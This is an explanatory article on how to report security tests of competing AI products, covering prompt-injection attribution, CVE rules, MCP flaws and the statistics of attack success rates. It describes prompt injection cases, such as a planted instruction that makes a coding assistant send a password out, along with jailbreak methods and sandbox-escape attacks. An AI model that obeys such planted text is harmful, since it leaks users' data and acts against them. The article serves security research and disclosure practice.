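# Reporting Security Findings Across Competing AI Products Without Ranking the Vendors

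## What must a security report on several AI products decide?

In a comparative security study, researchers run the same attacks against several competing products and report the results. University groups, government institutes and industry bodies all publish such studies of AI products. The results affect companies that compete for the same customers. Besides checking their measurements, the researchers must therefore decide whether a flaw belongs to one product or to something all the products share, whether to name the companies, whether to score each product, and whether to rank the products.

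### An invented study of five coding assistants

Suppose a research team tests five coding assistants, programs that read a software project, edit its files and run commands on the user's computer. The assistants, called A to E, come from five different companies, and all connect to outside tools through the same public specification. The team runs the same prompt injection test 100 times against each assistant. The attack succeeds 12 times against A, 15 against B, 18 against C, 21 against D and 40 against E.

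In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV together, and current models enforce no boundary between the two. In the invented test, the assistant uses an outside tool to fetch a document containing a planted instruction to send a dummy password to an outside address. An attempt succeeds if the password arrives.

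A vendor is the company that sells or operates an assistant, and the assistant is the product. A product consists of a model, which is the trained AI system, and a harness. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, permissions and approval prompts, such as the question a user must answer before a command runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. Anthropic describes its coding assistant, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, but people also use "Claude Code" to mean the two together.

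A coding agent's model and harness can come from different companies, and both affect the result. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in software projects and set coding agents to work on them. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, and more attacks succeeded in Codex. A results column labelled only "GPT-5.4" would omit the harness, which was also part of what the team tested.

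The test procedure covers the attacks, the settings, the product versions, the number of attempts and the success criteria. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged to have succeeded under that procedure, here 12% for A and 40% for E. Zhu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success when a dummy server received a secret they had placed on the test machine, which leaves little room for disagreement. In other studies, a person or a second model reads the transcript and decides whether the attack succeeded.

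A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for a specific software vulnerability, which lets vendors, customers and researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a concrete instance of a weakness in a product, so an attack success rate such as E's 40% would not qualify. If the team found a mistake in E's harness that lets one kind of command skip the approval prompt, that mistake could receive an identifier. The same rules advise against cataloguing the mere bypass of a detection technique that is widely known to be imperfect, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A prompt injection that gets past a filter may therefore receive no identifier.

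### Five ways to write it up

The team could publish a named ranking:

> Assistant A resisted the attack best, with 12 of 100 attempts succeeding, followed by B (15), C (18) and D (21). Assistant E came last, with 40.

A buyer gets something close to a recommendation. E's vendor learns how far it trails four competitors, and its customers learn this at the same time. An attacker learns which product is most often vulnerable to this attack. Another researcher gets five figures and a claim to test, that A would finish ahead of B again, though whether 100 attempts each can separate 12 from 15 is a separate statistical question. If the team had published only the places, readers would not have known that 3 attempts separate A from B and 19 separate D from E.

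*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) ranks models rather than complete products. In a public competition, 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. A chart lists the models in decreasing order of attack success rate, from 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The second form is a named table without an order:

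> We made 100 attempts against each product and list the number of successes in the order we tested them: C 18, E 40, A 12, D 21, B 15. We do not claim that any product is more secure overall than another.

The disclaimer leaves every number in the table, so a buyer or an attacker can still sort the products in a few seconds. It changes the claim the authors have to defend. A's vendor can still advertise the figure of 12, but it cannot truthfully say that the team ranked A first. E's vendor still sees 40 beside its name. Other researchers get the same data, along with the authors' view of which conclusions the data support.

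*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a grid of this sort. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open specification for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The team tested seven applications that use MCP against four types of attack and marked each result safe, partial or unsafe. One application, Cline, prevented three of the attacks and failed completely against the fourth, a pattern that a single place in a ranking would have hidden.

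In masked results, labels replace the names:

> Successes in 100 attempts: System 1, 21; System 2, 12; System 3, 40; System 4, 15; System 5, 18.

A buyer now knows that the products differed more than threefold in this test but can't act on it. Each vendor can see all the results but can only guess which are its own, unless the team has privately told it. An attacker learns that one of five products is much weaker than the rest but would have to repeat the test to find out which. Another researcher can study how much the results vary but can't check any figure against the product it describes or see whether that product's next version does better.

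MLCommons, an industry consortium, masked its results in this way in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which labels the 39 systems it covers "De-Identified System 1" and so on. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to comply with requests that its developer wants it to refuse.) The benchmark reports that 35 of the 39 earned a lower grade under attack than without it, but does not identify the four that kept their grade.

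Aggregate results go further and pool the products:

> Of 500 attempts against five widely used coding assistants, 106 succeeded (21.2%).

The pooled rate is higher than the rate of every product except E, which accounts for 40 of the 106 successes. Without E, it would be 16.5%. A buyer learns that coding assistants as a class have this problem, but may wrongly take one in five as typical of each. The vendors of A and E can't learn from the pooled rate how their own products did. An attacker can take it as a sign that the attack is worth trying on assistants in general. Another researcher can compare it with a later total, but if that total is lower, the products may have improved or the later team may have left E out.

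A single report can mix aggregate and masked results. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* relies mainly on pooled results. The report's stated aim is to show trends, and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". In one place, though, it compares two unnamed systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of the second, "Model B", which was released six months later.

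A protocol-level finding needs evidence that the 500 attempts do not supply. Suppose that the team also reads the specification through which all five assistants connect to outside tools, and finds a gap in it. The report could then read:

> The specification that all five assistants follow provides no way to mark fetched text as untrusted. Its maintainers should add one.

This version omits the fact that E gave way 40 times, but a buyer still learns from it that switching from E to A would leave the gap in place. The vendors learn that they share a weakness none of them can repair alone. The maintainers of the specification, who had no part in the other four versions, learn what to change. An attacker learns that untested products probably have the same gap. Another researcher can check the claim against the text of the specification or against a sixth assistant.

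### Two meanings of "protocol-level"

Researchers use the word "protocol" for both a communication standard and the plan of an experiment. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls the plan of an attack test a "jailbreaking protocol". An author who promises "protocol-level results" and no vendor rankings could therefore mean that the flaw lies in a specification or design the products share, which is a protocol-level finding in the sense used above. The author could also mean that the numbers hold only under the stated test procedure, which is a procedure-bound result, with no claim about a product's overall security.

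*A2ABreak* (2026) reports purely protocol-level findings about A2A, a specification for communication between AI agents. The researchers turned the written specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, searched it for weaknesses and validated eleven. They reported the two most severe to the specification's maintainers at the Linux Foundation. A report can describe flaws of this kind without giving an attack success rate for any vendor's product. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) similarly describes a flaw in the MCP specification, which lets an outside tool server declare its own capabilities and gives the application no way to verify them.

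The main experiment by Zhu and colleagues illustrates the other meaning. They ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4, varying the task, the wording of the request and the extra instructions given to the agent. When the task was to fix a bug, 8.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45.5% when it was to run the project's tests. Both figures are correct for the same product. In these runs the agent had permission to perform every operation without asking, so neither figure shows how often attacks would succeed with approval prompts switched on. A careful report of E's result in the invented study would likewise state the version of E, its settings, the task and the date before giving the 40 successes.

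Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements from evaluative claims. If one attack method succeeds in 65% of attempts on a system and another in 40%, it is descriptive to say that the first succeeded more often in that test. Calling the first method superior is evaluative and needs an argument about cases outside the test. Similarly, the statement that 40 attempts succeeded against E and 12 against A is descriptive, but concluding from it that A is safer than E is evaluative.

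A critic can refute a protocol-level finding by showing that the specification already contains the supposedly missing safeguard, or that products can follow the specification without inheriting the weakness. To refute a procedure-bound result, a critic reruns the test and gets different numbers. A protocol-level finding goes out of date when the maintainers revise the specification, while a procedure-bound result may go out of date with the vendor's next update. Classifying a finding as one kind or the other doesn't settle whether to name the product, since "40 of 100 attempts succeeded against E" is procedure-bound and names E.

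A study can report facts about both a shared specification and individual products. Huang and colleagues point out that the MCP specification does not require applications to check the tool descriptions they receive. They also found that five of their seven applications made no automatic check, though the specification did not forbid one. Products that share a gap can still differ in how much of an attack gets through. On the attack that tried to read sensitive files, Claude Desktop and Claude Code ran the same model, but the study's grid lists Claude Desktop as safe and Claude Code as partial.

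### Four choices

Each of the five write-ups combines four decisions that a team can make separately. Attribution is deciding whether the flaw lies in a model, a harness, their combination or a shared specification. Naming is deciding whether to identify the products and vendors. Scoring turns the results into a number or grade, and ordering ranks the products from best to worst.

| Form of report | Flaw attributed to | Vendors' products named | Scores | Order |
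|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named ranking | Each product | Yes | Usually one per product | Yes |
| Named table without an order | Each product | Yes | One per product | No |
| Masked results | Each product | No | One per product | Optional |
| Aggregate results | The products as a group | No, or only as a list of those tested | One pooled figure | No |
| Protocol-level finding | The shared specification or design | Not necessarily | None needed | No |

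The team could also combine these choices in other ways. It could name all five assistants without scoring them, reporting only that the attack worked at least once on each. It could rank the masked systems from best to worst. It could attribute the underlying gap to the specification and still publish a table of how often the attack worked on each named product. Whichever form the report takes, the team can practise coordinated disclosure, telling the vendors about the flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before publication.

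How the team scores products matters even before anyone sorts the scores. Suppose the team replaced its counts with grades, calling any product with fewer than 20 successes "good" and the rest "poor". C, with 18 successes, would be graded "good", while D, with 21, would get the same "poor" grade as E, with 40.

A report's layout can also rank the products even if nobody decided to rank them. The five invented assistants happen to have the same order alphabetically as by count, so a team that listed them alphabetically to stay neutral would still print the ranking.

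## When does a flaw belong to a shared protocol or design, and when to one product?

In the invented study, the planted instruction worked at least 12 times against every assistant, and 40 times against E. A gap in the specification that all five follow could explain why none of them stopped the attack every time, but not why E did so much worse than A. The flaw could lie in any of six layers.

| Layer | In the invented study | Who can repair it |
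|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules all five assistants follow when they connect to tools | The specification's maintainers |
| Shared software base | A code library or editor that several assistants build on | The maintainers of that library or editor |
| Model | The trained system that reads the fetched document | The model's developer |
| Harness | The code that decides which actions need approval | The assistant's vendor |
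| Default settings | Whether approval prompts are on after installation | The assistant's vendor |
| User's configuration | Whether the user later switched them off | The user or the user's employer |

Many attacks need a weakness in more than one layer. In the invented test, the model follows the planted text, and the harness then sends the password without the user's approval. Either a better model or a stricter harness could stop the attack, so deciding where the flaw lies is partly deciding who should repair it.

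A flaw in a protocol's specification is easy to confuse with a flaw in the software that products share. Developers usually add the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a product with a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library that handles the connection. Under MCP's *Security Policy*, maintainers who receive a report about one official SDK check whether the others have the same flaw, because many flaws come from patterns that several SDKs implement in the same way. They bring in the specification's maintainers if the root cause is a defect in the specification. Finding a flaw in several SDKs is a good reason to read the specification, but it doesn't show that the specification is wrong.

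### A test for attribution

A team can work through four questions:

1. Does every implementation that follows the specification show the flaw?
2. Does any product avoid it, and how?
3. Does it persist when the team swaps the model or the harness and leaves everything else alone?
4. Does it appear under the default settings, or only after a user has changed them?

The team first checks whether the specification forbids the behaviour. If it does, the product is at fault, even if many competitors do the same. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* describes how some tool servers accept a login token issued for a different service and pass it on. MCP's authorization rules explicitly forbid this, so the flaw belongs to the server that does it.

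If a specification requires the flawed behaviour, every compliant product will have the flaw, so finding one compliant product without it shows that the specification doesn't require it. In most real disputes, the specification permits both a safe and an unsafe implementation. Critics can then fairly blame the vendor for choosing the unsafe option and the specification for allowing it.

A protocol-level claim is more useful if a test could prove it wrong. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) analysed MCP and three specifications for communication between agents (A2A, Agora and ANP). They identified twelve protocol-level risks and made qualitative judgments of likelihood and impact during the designs' creation, operation and update phases. For MCP, they also turned one risk into a falsifiable claim. MCP does not require applications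 to verify which provider a tool comes from, so the researchers connected several tool servers at once and measured how often a tool from the wrong provider ran under several policies for choosing between tools. If this happened only under a careless policy, application developers could solve the problem themselves, but if it happened under every realistic policy, the missing requirement in the specification would be the better explanation.

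When a product avoids the flaw, the team has to find out why. Suppose A had blocked every attempt because it asks the user before sending data to a new address. The other four vendors could add the same check without violating the specification. If A had instead failed to open the document, its clean result would not be evidence of a defence.

Testers can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, so the difference in successful attacks points to the harness. Outsiders can't always do this, because a vendor may offer its harness only with its own models. In that case, they can attribute the result only to the combination of model and harness.

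An attack that still works after both swaps may come from the specification or from a weakness common to all current models, such as the missing boundary between instructions and data that David C described. Because of that missing boundary, even products that share no specification will be open to prompt injection.

The CVE Program advises treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if they allow direct exploitation or lead to security behaviour that users would not expect. Defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented may be an exception. If an authorized user weakens the product by making a well-documented change to its settings, the resulting exposure should not count as a vulnerability.

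### How many CVE identifiers does a shared flaw get?

The CVE Program has to decide whether a flaw found in five products counts as one vulnerability or five. Its current rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and bind the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, many of which are vendors cataloguing flaws in their own products.

| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Products share the vulnerable code | One, which they share |
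| Products do not share the code, or the assigner is unsure | Normally one for each product |
| The flaw comes from using a specification, and a secure way to use it exists | One for each known vulnerable implementation |
| The specification offers no secure way | One |
| The assigner is unsure whether a secure way exists | Normally one for each known vulnerable implementation |

In the invented study, if an assistant could mark fetched text as untrusted on its own and still follow the specification, a secure implementation would be possible, and the five vulnerable assistants would get five identifiers. If the specification made that impossible, all five would share one identifier. A worse specification therefore leads to fewer identifiers. Five identifiers don't prove that the vendors could have done better, because the assistants would also get five if it were unclear whether a secure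 implementation was possible.

A similar rule applies to libraries. If a vendor updates a library to remove a flaw, the update does not count as a new vulnerability in the vendor's product, and the vendor's notice should cite the library's identifier.

The CVE rules depend heavily on whether someone can fix two flaws independently. *The CVE program's new rules*, a 2024 article from the code-security company Semgrep, criticises this idea as too vague to be useful. Updating a flawed protocol may in principle repair every product that uses it, but that may be unrealistic. An assigner who counts the theoretical repair will reach a different total for the same flaw than one who counts the realistic repairs.

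A vendor that assigns its own identifiers decides first whether a flaw gets one, and it can decline because it considers the behaviour intended. If it declines and the flaw is already public, the case passes to a supervising organisation in the programme. Anyone who disagrees with a decision may dispute it, and a disputed record must include a tag and an explanation.

### MCPSecBench

MCPSecBench is a set of attacks, servers and test software for products that use MCP. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it in *MCPSECBENCH* to run 17 types of attack, 15 times each, on three platforms. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that it violated the paper's security requirements. One of the 17 types applied only to Cursor.

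The paper, dated 13 February 2026, covers three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), OpenAI with GPT-4.1 (April 2025), and the code editor Cursor, version 2.3.29, with default settings. For OpenAI, it mentions only the company's kit for building agents, not a finished application. The results describe versions that were current, or already old, at the beginning of 2026.

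The paper singles out four attack types that succeeded in all 45 attempts. The three platforms came from different companies and had different harnesses, so the uniform result suggests a cause outside any one product. Two of these attack types target the connection between the application and the tool server. In one, an attacker on the network reads or changes the traffic. In the other, a malicious web page reaches a tool server running on the user's computer. None of the three platforms had authentication to stop either attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the MCP specification lacks built-in protection and leaves security to the people who implement it.

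Traffic interception can reasonably be reported as a protocol-level flaw, since a product can follow the specification without encrypting or authenticating a local connection. The case is weaker for the web-page attack, because the specification in force at the time required servers to check where incoming web requests came from, to prevent this kind of attack. A server that omits the check breaks the specification, and MCPSecBench supplies its own servers.

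The other two attacks that worked on all three platforms have more to do with the test procedure and the products than with MCP. In one, the testers connected each platform through an outdated third-party program with a flaw that already had its own CVE identifier. All three platforms failed to contain the damage, but the flaw was in the program. In the other, the testers gave each platform a faulty configuration file, which stopped the platform from working. Each vendor could handle such a file more gracefully without any change to MCP.

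The paper's results table shows five more attack types that succeeded every time on all three platforms, for a total of nine. One of them got the models to reveal their available tools. It worked every time when the testers explicitly asked for the complete list, but the responses varied when they left that request out. A 100% success rate on all three platforms may therefore simply mean that the attack was strong enough to hide the differences between the products.

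The rates did differ for host-side attacks, which target the main application and the computer it runs on. Across four attack types, they averaged 58.3% for Claude Desktop, 75% for OpenAI and 81.7% for Cursor.

| Host-side attack type | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable client program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure network configuration | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Escape from a restricted environment | 0% | 100% | 100% |
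| Vulnerable tool server | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Average | 58.3% | 75% | 81.7% |

The shared specification cannot account for these differences, because it was the same for all three platforms. Two of the four attacks in each average always worked, so the differences come entirely from the other two. On the escape attack, Claude Desktop refused all 15 attempts and the other two platforms refused none. Yang and colleagues credit a permission check, which would be part of the harness. The refusals could equally have come from the model, Opus 4.5, and the study did not separate the two explanations by running one chosen model in all three harnesses.

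OpenAI, too, refused none of the attempts in the last row. Its 0% there, which looks like the best result in the table, came from technical failures such as a missing file. An attack in which one tool secretly alters another's output succeeded once in 15 attempts against Cursor, 3 times against Claude Desktop and 8 times against OpenAI. Cursor's low count also had a technical cause. The attack needed repeated tool calls within a single turn, which Cursor's harness restricts, and Cursor had not detected the attack itself.

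Yang and colleagues still call Claude Desktop the most robust of the three and Cursor the most susceptible. Their data show that these setups behaved differently, but not whether the model, the harness or the testers' missing files caused the difference.

### IDEsaster

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on more than 30 vulnerabilities that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found in AI coding tools over six months. Twenty-four of them had received CVE identifiers. Marzouk named the set IDEsaster, after "integrated development environment" (IDE), a programmer's editor. The products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with ordinary editor features to steal data or run commands. Several attack chains worked against every tool tested, which Marzouk called the most surprising finding.

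Marzouk traces the problem to the editors the AI tools are built on. Vendors treated long-standing editor features as safe because only a person had been able to use them. Once vendors added an agent that acts by itself, text planted in a project could lead the agent to misuse those features.

The tools affected by IDEsaster are built on different editors. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro use the open-source code of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, Junie works in JetBrains' editors, and Zed is its own editor, so a fault in one company's code would not affect all of them. But every vendor made the same design decision, which was to give an agent access to features the vendor had never reviewed with an agent in mind. IDEsaster is therefore a protocol-level finding in the broad sense that includes shared designs, even though no specification required this one. Each vendor could also change its own product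 without waiting for the others, for instance by asking the user before the agent edits a sensitive settings file.

The 24 identifiers are a poor basis for comparing those vendors. Some of the flaws had no identifier when the report appeared, and a vendor that readily catalogues its flaws will get more identifiers than one that calls its flaws intended behaviour.

### When "everyone is affected" becomes an excuse

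The main objection to protocol-level findings is that they can understate vendors' responsibility. If a report concludes that every product has the flaw, no vendor looks worse than its competitors, and customers may wait for a new specification when a vendor could already have protected them. For example, blaming MCP alone for unchecked tool descriptions would leave out the two applications in Huang and colleagues' study that checked them automatically. Such findings can also shift blame to a specification's maintainers, who have no control over how vendors use it.

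This argument arose over email encryption when *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker who had obtained an encrypted email could alter it so that the recipient's email program decrypted it and leaked the text. The paper found ways to leak text in 10 of 28 programs that supported OpenPGP and 23 of 35 that supported S/MIME, the two main standards. It recommended updating both standards, but noted that some programs had even worse faults of their own.

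The developers of GnuPG, a widely used implementation of OpenPGP, rejected the attribution. OpenPGP already had an integrity check that could detect altered messages, and GnuPG issued a warning when the check failed. They blamed email programs that ignored the warning and displayed the message anyway. The CVE record for the OpenPGP flaw, CVE-2017-17688, describes a weakness that the specification allows, but it is tagged as disputed, with a note that third parties blame applications that mishandle the integrity check.

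The attribution test gives different results for the two standards. With OpenPGP, 18 of the 28 programs had no such leak and the standard included a defence, so much of the flaw belongs to the programs that failed to use it properly. S/MIME had no comparable integrity check in general use (its 2019 revision added one), which makes the case for attributing the flaw to the standard stronger. Still, 12 of the 35 S/MIME programs did not leak, because the attack also depended on how a program displayed the message.

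### The 2026 dispute over how MCP starts local tools

MCP has a mode called stdio, in which an application starts a tool server as a program on the same computer. The application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it even if the command doesn't start a tool server. An attacker who can influence the command can therefore run other programs on that computer.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical flaw in MCP's architecture. The company, which sells software security products, had asked Anthropic to change the official SDKs to run only declared or approved commands, arguing that one such change would protect every project that depends on the SDKs. In SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, OX describes leaving the burden to downstream developers as "a structural failure that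 guarantees vulnerability at scale".

Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival approach to securing agents, it replied that running the command is an explicit part of how stdio works and that "this design does represent a secure default". Several other companies took the same position, including LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications and holds that application developers must check untrusted input. According to bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the maintainers argue for flexibility, saying that a universal standard should not limit what developers can run. The project's security policy adds that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it, and that the stdio mode was never meant as a barrier against such a server.

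GitHub's installation held up in OX's tests, according to SecurityWeek, so a defence is possible. LiteLLM, a program that gives applications access to many models, repaired its own version. In *Security Update*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), explained that an attacker already needed a valid access key and that the repaired version also requires an administrator's role. Their headline describes the flaw as command injection "via Anthropic's MCP SDK", but the official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-30623*, describes LiteLLM as the software that runs the commands without validation.

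Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but flyingpenguin reports that OX got past this filter in a single step. That supports OX's argument that a safe mechanism in the SDK would work better than hundreds of separate filters. However, flyingpenguin accepts that 915 installations of LangFlow, a tool designed for local use, were reachable from the public internet, which is at least partly due to how users configured them.

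OX lists CVE identifiers for ten products, two of which share an identifier, and attributes the flaws to a single root cause. But under the CVE rules, a flaw in shared code should get one identifier, so the separate identifiers suggest that the assigners saw separate failures to use the SDK safely, or were unsure whether the flaw was shared.

The word "protocol" added to the confusion. OX calls its proposed SDK change a "protocol-level change", but an SDK is part of the shared software base, and its maintainers can often make it safer without changing the specification. Tom's Hardware also points out that the Linux Foundation now governs MCP itself, while Anthropic still maintains the reference SDKs.

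On this evidence, the specification does not force products to be vulnerable, because GitHub and LiteLLM protected theirs. The official SDKs make the unsafe choice easy, and Anthropic could change that. Vendors' own choices also mattered. OX found Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all vulnerable, but only Windsurf could be attacked without user action. It applied a change to its tool settings and ran the new command immediately, whereas Cursor asked the user to accept the change first.

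## When can results from different products be compared?

Once a team has traced a flaw to individual products, it has a success rate for each one. In the invented study, out of 100 attempts on each product, 12 succeeded on A, 15 on B, 18 on C, 21 on D and 40 on E. How useful that order is to a buyer depends on what the five numbers measure and how precisely.

### What an attack success rate estimates

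Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, which sells AI products, argue that researchers often draw conclusions that their comparisons of attack success rates can't support. Readers want to know how often an attack would succeed in further attempts of the same kind. The rate observed in 100 attempts is an estimate of that probability, much as a poll of 1,000 voters is an estimate of how a country will vote.

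The probability has a definite value only once someone has defined "the same kind." The paper does this with a threat model, which has three parts: the criteria for success, the goals an attacker might have and how common each is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The team also needs a rule for combining attempts. It can count every attempt separately, or count a goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds. If two teams differ on any of these points, their rates estimate different quantities, even if both call the result an attack success rate.

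A fair comparison requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, so that a difference between them would be evidence about safety. Measurement validity means that each observed rate accurately measures the intended quantity. Suppose a medical trial compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The comparison would be incoherent however many patients took part. If the trial used three years for both groups but missed some of the deaths in one of them, the comparison would be coherent but the measurement would be invalid.

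The argument doesn't apply to a test meant only to find an example of a flaw. One successful attack proves that the attack can work, so no rate is needed.

### Rates that measure different things

The paper's main example of incoherence involves attack methods, but the same mistake can affect product comparisons. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Yangsibo Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models, against 31% for an established method. They collected 392 responses to each request with their own method and picked the most promising one, but collected only one response per request with the established method. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

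Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, taking 49 responses to every request under each of the original settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% at most settings. But the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. At high temperatures, some requests that had almost never produced a harmful response began to do so occasionally, which was often enough to produce at least one in 49 tries.

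They also took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues (2024) had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attack succeeded), so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, a score below 60% is not evidence that a jailbreak works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

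Press comparisons of AI products contain the same mistake. The technology news site VentureBeat published a table with a row for single attempts in coding, which lists 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. The 89% came from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, the 5% came from requests for malicious code, and the 4.7% came from a separate test of tool use. For coding, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the report released with the model, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.3% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. VentureBeat does acknowledge below the table that differences in attacks, attempts and success criteria make direct comparison difficult.

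Vendors' own documents don't yet provide comparable results. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings, some of them with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, covering only its connections to outside services. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

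Results reported under one model's name can cover two models. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1, if a filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The results are a reasonable measure of what users will experience, but a rate for another company's model on its own would measure something different.

### Repeated attempts can reverse an order

Suppose someone tries the same attack on two products, P and Q. Against P, it always works on 10% of tasks and never works on the rest. Against Q, each attempt has a 5% chance of working, whatever the task.

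| Product | Tasks on which the attack works at least once in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 10% |
| Q | 5% | 40% |

Q looks twice as safe as P after one attempt but four times as vulnerable after ten, when the chance that at least one attack on Q has succeeded is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The order flips at the third attempt. Q is the better choice if an attacker gets only one chance, such as a single planted email, and P is better if the attacker can keep trying.

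Real models fall somewhere between P and Q. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The much lower actual rate at a hundred attempts suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios, as with P, and hardly ever in others.

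Those figures are now out of date. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced results from a Gray Swan benchmark on which the rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% within fifteen. The rate for Opus 4.8 rose from 0.5% to 5.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0% within fifteen attempts. Unlike the VentureBeat table, this comparison uses the same benchmark and number of attempts for each model, although it was published by Anthropic, whose model had the best result. The 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to measure Anthropic's progress, because the attacks and the number of attempts both differ.

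Large numbers of attempts can also make a test look bigger than it is. In Anthropic's test of models that operate a computer, an automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, it succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without extra safeguards and 92.9% with them. Every 200-attempt figure in the results table is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. Each percentage would then be based on 14 results, not 2,800, and the apparent harm from the safeguards would come from a single scenario.

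### When the measurement is wrong

Even when two rates estimate the same kind of quantity, comparing them can mislead if the test requests are poor. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to break AI companies' usage policies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of them don't, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would arguably violate it, and answering two would not. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban. Many of the answers they counted as successes may have been harmless.

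Judges make mistakes too, and a judge can be equally accurate on two products and still favour one of them. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share t of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of failures, the expected observed rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose that half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed (α = 50%). On the first system, the judge labels 76% of the successful attacks (t) and 16% of the failed ones (f) as successes. On the second, t is 90% and f is 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system, yet the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. The observed rates are from the Microsoft paper, and the error shares behind them are from Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from a company that makes testing software.

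Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) scored the same jailbreak with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A scoring rule can distort a comparison as much as a judge can. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a capability test of graduate-level science questions, many of which Claude Fable 5 refused to answer. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when the testers passed the refused questions to an older model, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when they counted refusals as failures.

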